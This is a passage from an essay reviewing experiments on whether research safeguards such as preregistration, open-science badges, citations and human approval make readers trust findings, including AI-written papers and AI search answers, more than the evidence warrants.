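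The framework could be tested by randomly assigning projects to use it or not. Zhou and Yu say they could not have had a control group because nobody can produce the same manuscript twice, once with the framework and once without, but random assignment doesn't require this. With AI agents, researchers could even give the same question to fresh copies of a model, some with the framework and some without. The study would have to be large, with about 290 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong conclusions from 30% to 20%.

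Of the four main frameworks, only ResearchLoop comes with a comparison of work done with and without it. That comparison measured references and working code, not whether the research conclusions were true. He et al. compared ARATest with LLM judges, but only on how well each found errors.

Readers in the same study could also rate their confidence in each paper, with the audit records attached for half of them. If the records raised confidence in wrong papers as much as in right ones, they would give the wrong papers unwarranted credibility.

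## Experiments on whether safeguards raise trust too far

Most experiments on safeguards test whether readers' trust rises, not whether it rises too far. Some increase is reasonable if the safeguard is informative.

Suppose 60% of the papers in a field are right, as are 70% of those with an "audited" label. Anna's confidence in a paper rises from 60% to 85% when she sees the label, which is 15 percentage points too high. Ben's rises from 40% to 60%. The label raises his confidence twice as much as it should, yet he still trusts labelled papers too little. A study that reported only the increases (25 points and 20 points) would make Anna and Ben look much the same.

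Researchers can avoid this problem by using claims they know to be right or wrong, as in the study proposed for the research frameworks. Or they can use an empty safeguard, such as a citation to an unrelated page. Such a safeguard gives no evidence about whether the claim is true, so any confidence it adds is unjustified.

### Preregistration

*The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020) tested whether academics trust preregistered findings more. The researchers emailed about 9,000 academics who had published psychology papers, and 654 completed the experiment. Each read about a fictional study in which caffeine made people worse at mentally rotating objects, then rated their trust in the result from 1 to 9. Some participants were told that the paper mentioned no earlier plan, some that its author had posted a detailed plan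 online, and some that a journal had reviewed and provisionally accepted the plan in advance.

Participants then answered follow-up questions about these details and about whether the author was a stranger or a past collaborator. Field and colleagues excluded the 68% who answered wrongly or hadn't noticed, which left only 24 of the 216 people who had read about a posted plan. With so few people, the results were ambiguous.

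When Field and colleagues included the participants they had excluded, average trust was about 4.9 without a plan and 5.3 with a posted one. A simple comparison of those two groups puts the difference between 0.1 and 0.8 points, but a Bayesian analysis of all the conditions was again inconclusive. An earlier pilot with simpler materials had produced very strong evidence that preregistration raised trust. Field and colleagues suspect that their follow-up questions were confusing, so some of the people they excluded may have noticed the plan. If most of them did miss it, even academics can overlook a safeguard that they read about a minute earlier.

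In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by giving participants a glossary and making them pass a comprehension test. Participants then read about invented criminal cases in which a lawyer cited a study of false memories, and rated their confidence in the study on a 100-point scale. Each of the two experiments had about 90 participants with doctorates and about 90 without.

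| Change in the study's description | Average confidence, people with doctorates | Average confidence, laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| From about 10 participants to about 1,000 | 43 to 70 | 53 to 68 |
| From no information to "preregistered" | 55 to 58 | 60 to 60 |
| From a single original study to a replication | 57 to 62 | No clear change |
| From a single original study to a meta-analysis, which combines many studies | 57 to 64 | No clear change |

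The three-point rise for preregistration among people with doctorates could be due to chance, and the evidence from laypeople favoured no effect. None of the changes affected how guilty participants thought the suspect was, even when confidence rose a lot.

Readers who trust a study only a little more when it is labelled "preregistered" may not be making much of a mistake. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies more often included power analyses, but they did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. The comparison does not show how many of the findings were true.

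*Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that preregistration badges will create false confidence, because a filed plan limits flexible analysis but does nothing about sampling error or poor measurement. This is a sound account of what a plan can do, but the evidence that readers are misled is a set of remarks by colleagues, such as the claim that a finding can be trusted because the study was preregistered. Some readers clearly think this, but the experiments do not suggest that the average reader does.

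### Badges for open research

Some journals print badges on papers whose authors have shared their data or materials, or preregistered the study. *Do Open Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (Schneider, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of a paper's title page. One showed badges the paper had earned, one showed that it had not earned them, and one had no badges at all. The published version (2022) covers 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public, each of whom saw two of the three pages.

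As expected, student teachers and scientists trusted the researchers more when badges marked their work as open. Among the public, earned badges did not clearly raise trust compared with an ordinary page without badges. Seeing that a paper had failed to earn its badges apparently mattered more to the public than seeing that it had earned them.

Other studies of the public are just as mixed. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) surveyed 504 people in Germany and ran an experiment with another 588. Open practices had a positive effect on trust in both, but the experiment's results were less consistent. The review *The societal impact of Open Science* describes that experiment as inconclusive, but also reports experiments by Song and colleagues in which Americans rated open research as more credible. According to SIPS's *Trust in (open) science* (2025), an abstract from a psychology conference,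 people say open practices would increase their trust, but experiments had found no effect on trust in specific studies.

The badge experiments also measured trust in scientists, which is different from belief in a result. Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues found in *Facets of Trust in Science* that people can regard researchers as competent and ethical even when their results are inconsistent. It is reasonable to think better of researchers who share their data, since sharing makes it easier for others to expose mistakes, but it is harder to justify believing their conclusions for that reason alone.

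Readers could also misunderstand what a badge certifies. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 psychology articles with open-data badges. The analysts succeeded for nine articles on their own and for six more with the original authors' help, but could not fully reproduce the other ten. A reader who assumed the badge meant that the numbers would reproduce would have been wrong about 40% of these articles.

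Badges may still help by changing what authors do. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports that editors saw authors comply more with journal policies after journals introduced badges, although other changes may have contributed. A randomised trial at *BMJ Open* found that offering a badge did not lead more authors to share data.

### Citations that readers seldom open

A citation is a simple safeguard, because it lets a reader compare a claim with its source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust even when nobody checks them. They had 303 people each ask ten questions on a website that answered with ChatGPT. Participants saw zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some of those who saw citations were given links chosen at random from other people's questions.

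Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points compared with no citations, and five raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones. According to the paper's summary, trust rose even when the citations were random. But a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance, especially since each person's ten ratings are not independent.

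The relevant citations provide better evidence of misplaced trust, because they too gave participants almost no information about whether an answer was correct. The website searched for pages related to an answer that ChatGPT had already written, and attached them whether or not the answer was right. The presence of a citation therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and participants could learn something only by looking at the source. They could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations.

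Participants who checked the links trusted the answers less, but checking may not have lowered their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations. But they didn't become noticeably more suspicious of later answers, even after seeing an irrelevant link.

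The experiment can't show whether participants trusted ChatGPT too much overall, since they chose their own questions and nobody recorded which answers were right. Their average rating was 7.7 even without citations, and that may have been too high or too low.

A larger preregistered experiment on AI search, with a sample representative of the US population, gives clearer evidence that links and citations increase trust even when they are incorrect or invented. This matters more because well-presented statements can be poorly supported. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reported that in an earlier generation of AI search engines, the statements that seemed most fluent and useful were less likely to be supported by their citations, while clumsy sentences often stayed closer to the sources.

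Even careful readers may check only whether a chatbot has accurately represented the sources it shows them, which can catch a misquotation but not the omission of a source that disagrees. *Who says that's true?* followed 30 people as they looked into everyday questions about science, health and food. When using a chatbot, many made this check instead of comparing several sources themselves.

Giving people a way to check an answer can still help them trust false content less and true content more, as a good safeguard should. In another experiment, participants who saw web search results alongside a chatbot's answers rated its invented content as less accurate than participants without search results did. One form of the search results also led people to rate true content as more accurate.

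### Reasons that explain nothing

An explanation can also reassure people who don't examine it. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a plain request. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised agreement to 93%, about the same as claiming to be in a rush. When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference, but claiming to be in a rush raised agreement from 24% to 42%.

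Believing a research claim is different from letting someone use a photocopier, and Langer's experiment suggests that people pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake. But research on AI advice has found a similar weakness. In many settings, people rely on the advice more when it merely includes an explanation, whether or not the advice is right. Readers might likewise trust an AI-written paper more because it comes with a long audit log, although a log, unlike Langer's empty reason, contains material that could expose a mistake.

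### Automated advice and human approval

Experiments on automated advice often use questions with known answers, so researchers can detect excessive trust directly. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared AI search with traditional search. When the AI was right, people made about equally accurate decisions with either tool, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people spot the AI's errors without affecting other outcomes.

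Warnings about uncertainty don't always work well. When 404 people answered medical questions in one experiment, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made them less likely to agree with an AI system and more accurate overall. But in the US experiment on AI search, highlighting the system's confidence lowered trust whether that confidence was high or low. Designers of research frameworks who want to state a check's limits beside its result should therefore test whether this helps readers judge the result better or only makes them trust it less.

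Experts can also rely too much on automated advice. In an experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. They gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 46%.

This matters for research because many safeguards end with a person's approval. Suppose an automated check lets through 10% of incorrect claims, and a reviewer working independently would catch half of those. Then 5% would get past both. If the reviewer instead accepts the software's verdict without checking it nine times out of ten, 9.5% would get through. Readers would see two safeguards in both cases, even though the reviewer's approval adds very little in the second.

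Ding and colleagues surveyed automated research systems and recorded where people intervene in each one. This information is useful, but we can't tell from it how often a person who approved a result would have caught a mistake. Researchers can measure the reliability of human oversight as they would measure software's, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. The survey itself gives a small example of why this is necessary, because its two coders agreed less often on matters of interpretation, such as how autonomous a system was, than on whether its developers had released particular files.

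Replacing human reviewers with AI is not obviously an improvement. The ChemCrow paper, which describes an early AI system for chemistry, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Newer models are much better, but an organisation that replaces a human reviewer with a model still needs to know how many errors each would miss.

### Illusions of understanding

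The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett think that AI may mislead scientists about more than individual results. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** scientists think they understand a phenomenon better than they do, for example because a model predicts it accurately.
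- **Exploratory breadth:** they think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can easily test.
- **Objectivity:** they think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

The illusion of objectivity is closely related to the mechanical objectivity that Porter described at the Army Corps of Engineers. Building an AI model can involve hundreds of choices about data and training. Messeri and Crockett write that these choices disappear behind the finished model's "objective sheen", especially for people who didn't build it. An AI reviewer might seem fairer than a human one because it has no friends or rivals, even if it consistently favours the methods its developers preferred.

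Messeri and Crockett support this account with earlier experiments. People are more likely to trust AI when a task seems objective, when it is difficult, and when their workload is high, and all three apply to much of science. People who search the internet for explanations overestimate how much they know, and so do students who answer test questions with AI help. These findings make the illusions plausible, but Messeri and Crockett did not test how often working scientists have them or whether AI makes them more common.

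Messeri and Crockett accept the objection that human scientists also mistake their own viewpoint for a neutral one. They argue that when scientists came from similar backgrounds, their shared assumptions were hard to see, and that widespread use of a few AI tools could recreate this problem. Even competent users could contribute to it, because the tools make some kinds of research so much more productive than others.

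AI can also make hidden choices easier to see. In the experiments with many AI analysts, researchers changed an agent's instructions or its stated beliefs and measured how its conclusions changed. A human scientist can't repeat an analysis with different beliefs. But rerunning an agent helps only if someone publishes all the reruns.

A person can also lack understanding without believing anything false. Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean has checked it may have no idea why it is true, but their confidence in the formal statement is justified. They have an illusion of understanding only if they wrongly think they could explain the proof. Science could therefore "produce more but understand less", as Messeri and Crockett worry, even if every safeguard worked.

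They do not oppose using AI in research, and they consider some uses low-risk, such as writing code that a scientist could have written anyway. Crockett, who uses machine learning, said in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* that using an AI tool does not automatically make science better.

### How far the evidence reaches

The main experiments differ in whom they tested and whether they could detect too much trust.

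| Experiment | Participants | Safeguard | Effect | Could it detect excessive trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | Academics | Preregistration | Unclear | No |
| Wiechert and colleagues | People with and without doctorates | Preregistration | No clear rise in confidence | No |
| Schneider and colleagues | Student teachers, social scientists, the public | Badges | More trust among student teachers and scientists | No |
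| Ding, Facciani and colleagues | Online participants | Citations | More trust | Partly, because the citations' presence carried no information |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Users of AI search | Colour-coded highlighting | Better detection of errors | Yes, because the correct answers were known |

The best evidence of excessive trust comes from studies of people using AI search or automated advice, not from studies of scientists reading papers. The surveys on p-values found that scientists can overrate a passed check. But the experiments on preregistration and badges recorded ratings on a scale, and we can't tell whether a rating of 6 out of 9 is too high without knowing how often such findings are true. None of the experiments in the table asked people to judge a complete AI-written paper with a label such as "verified" or "AI-audited".

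Applying these results to such papers therefore takes some guesswork. Scientists reading in their own field will probably notice more than members of the public asking a chatbot about health. But scientists who have hundreds of AI-written papers to read outside their field may behave more like the chatbot users, who looked at the links for only one answer in ten.

There is also evidence of too little trust. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes a project in which researchers predicted whether 21 social science findings would replicate. On average, 43% of the psychologists put the chance of failure at 50% or more. Eight of the 21 findings did fail, so this level of doubt was not excessive overall, but some psychologists doubted findings that replicated.

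Readers may discount research because an AI wrote it. Participants in the US experiment trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, and showing them that the system was highly confident lowered their trust further. If scientists react to AI-written papers in this way, they will sometimes reject sound results that have passed demanding checks. A safeguard could then make their judgements more accurate if it raised their confidence in sound papers more than in unsound ones.
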